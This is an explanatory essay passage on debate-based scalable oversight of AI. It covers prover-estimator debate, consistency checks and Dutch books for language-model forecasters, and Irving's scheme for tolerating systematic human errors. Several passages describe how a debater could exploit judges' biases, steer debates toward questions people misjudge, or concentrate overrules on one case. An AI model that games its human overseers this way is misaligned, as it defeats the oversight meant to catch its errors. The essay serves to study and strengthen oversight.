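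The designer could also wait for the season to end and use the outcome instead of the human's answer. If the estimator says 10%, the true chance is 30%, and the prover says 10% is too low, the prover's average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.20. The estimator can bring this down to zero only by saying 30%. Like other ways of scoring debaters against outcomes, this would need many resolved cases to work reliably.

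The published theorem does not cover this version. Its proof assumes that every part has a fixed answer that an honest prover knows, and that the answers combine by a yes-or-no rule. Probabilities combine by arithmetic. In the earlier example of the cracked chain, B's 30% is a weighted average over a cracked and a sound chain, 0.56 × 50% + 0.44 × 5%. A new theorem would have to bound how much errors in these figures can change the total. The splitting would also have to end at something a person can count or observe, such as the state of the chain.

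### Contradictory forecasts and sure losses

A judge who can't tell whether a debater's probabilities are right may still notice when they contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to find mistakes in AI systems whose answers people cannot judge directly. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible.

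Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI forecasters with ten logical rules. Four of them could apply to the spillway:

| Rule | Contradictory forecasts |
|---|---|
| The chances that an event happens and does not happen add up to 100% | The gate fails: 30%. It holds: 80% |
| An event cannot be more likely than another event that it implies | The gate fails in May: 30%. It fails this season: 25% |
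| The chance of two events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | The chain is cracked: 50%. The gate fails if it is cracked: 50%. Both: 40% |
| A probability equals the average over the possible findings, weighted by how likely each finding is | The chain is cracked: 56%. The gate fails if cracked: 50%. It fails if sound: 5%. It fails overall: 10% |

A forecaster who bets on contradictory probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. In the first row, the forecaster should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the gate fails and 80 cents for one that pays $1 if it holds. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 in either case. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster's probabilities are free of contradictions exactly when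 nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to measure contradictions in 15 recent models. They asked each model, in separate queries, for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning the next day's return on a stock. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to one range of returns, 38.33% to the range next to it and 81.67% to the two ranges together, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. A bettor could use these numbers to guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked.

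The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made contradictions worse in the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely.

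Contradictions almost disappeared when they asked that model about all 14 events at once. A judge should therefore put related questions to separate copies of a debater, because a copy that sees them all together can make its numbers agree without knowing anything more about the gate.

### Consistent numbers that are wrong

Debater A can pass all these checks. A says the gate has a 10% chance of failing and a 90% chance of holding, which add up to 100%. A's 11% chance of a cracked chain is also consistent with A's 10% chance of failure. B's 56% chance of a cracked chain is likewise consistent with B's 30% chance of failure, so only an inspection can show who is right.

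A forecaster can be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% satisfies several of the rules, including the first and last in the table. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. When two numbers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

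The more consistent AI forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested also tended to be more accurate. Violations of the rule in the third row of the table were the best predictor of accuracy, with a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. Violations of the first row's rule were an unreliable predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

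Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove the contradictions they found. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted consistency rules less often, but did not reliably improve on other rules or on accuracy. Training debaters to avoid contradictions could therefore teach them to give more consistent numbers that are no more accurate. The checks are more useful for helping one debater expose the other's contradictions, especially on questions that will not resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 such checks on forecasts about events up to 2028.

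Even these simple checks need some human judgement. A debater that gives a 30% chance that the gate fails and an 80% chance that it holds could reply that a gate can do both, by jamming for twenty minutes and then opening. The judge has to confirm that the two events are opposites before adding up the numbers.

Prover-estimator debate combines a consistency check with a check against reality. In every round but the last, it compares the estimator's new probabilities with its earlier one. The protocol can catch consistent but false probabilities only when the human answers the final question, so it depends on that answer being right.

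### Tolerating a small share of human errors

Even a protocol that solves the obfuscated arguments problem can fail if people make systematic errors, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement. In a comment on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner imagined people who always judge negatively worded claims improbable. The prover writes the parts and chooses which one people see, so it could exploit this bias. Irving agreed that a systematic bias could make the answer unsafe even if people examined every part.

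*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial defence against such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overrule the human's answers, provided it would do so on at most that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the claim wins only if it survives any set of errors of that size.

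This favours arguments that can lose a part and still hold. If the attacker can overrule people's answer about one of the five regions, the other four still guarantee 48 failures, but the claim loses if it can overrule two. A calculation in which every step must be right fails if the attacker overrules any one step.

The protection depends on which questions the share refers to. Suppose people misread every question about probabilities, and these make up 3% of the questions they normally answer. These errors would fall within a 5% limit on normal questions, but debaters could learn to end every debate with a question about probabilities, and people would then be wrong every time. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters produce. Designers can observe the debaters' questions but may not know the normal mix, and a low error rate on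 one set does not guarantee a low rate on the other.

Irving suggested that designers who know the mix of questions freeze a copy of the attacker before the debate and use it to decide which human answers to overrule. They can test the copy on sample questions to make sure it does not overrule too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid this.

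The AI researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε without a ground truth to compare people's answers with. Dai also worried that even a small limit could give the attacker too much power, and gave the example of deciding whether a particular computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so the attacker could overrule every one of them without exceeding the limit. Similarly, an attacker in the spillway dispute could use its whole allowance on the records of this one dam.

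Irving replied that designers could sometimes estimate ε by paying for better answers, such as from teams of experts with more time. This would show how often quick judgements differ from careful ones, but not how often both are wrong. The method would work best for questions about counts, where researchers can look up the answer. If the question is whether the evidence about a forty-year-old gate supports 30%, the experts may disagree about the reference class just as the debaters do, and there is no record to show who is right.

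Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It would give the largest error rate that designers can tolerate, which may be smaller than the rate at which people make mistakes.
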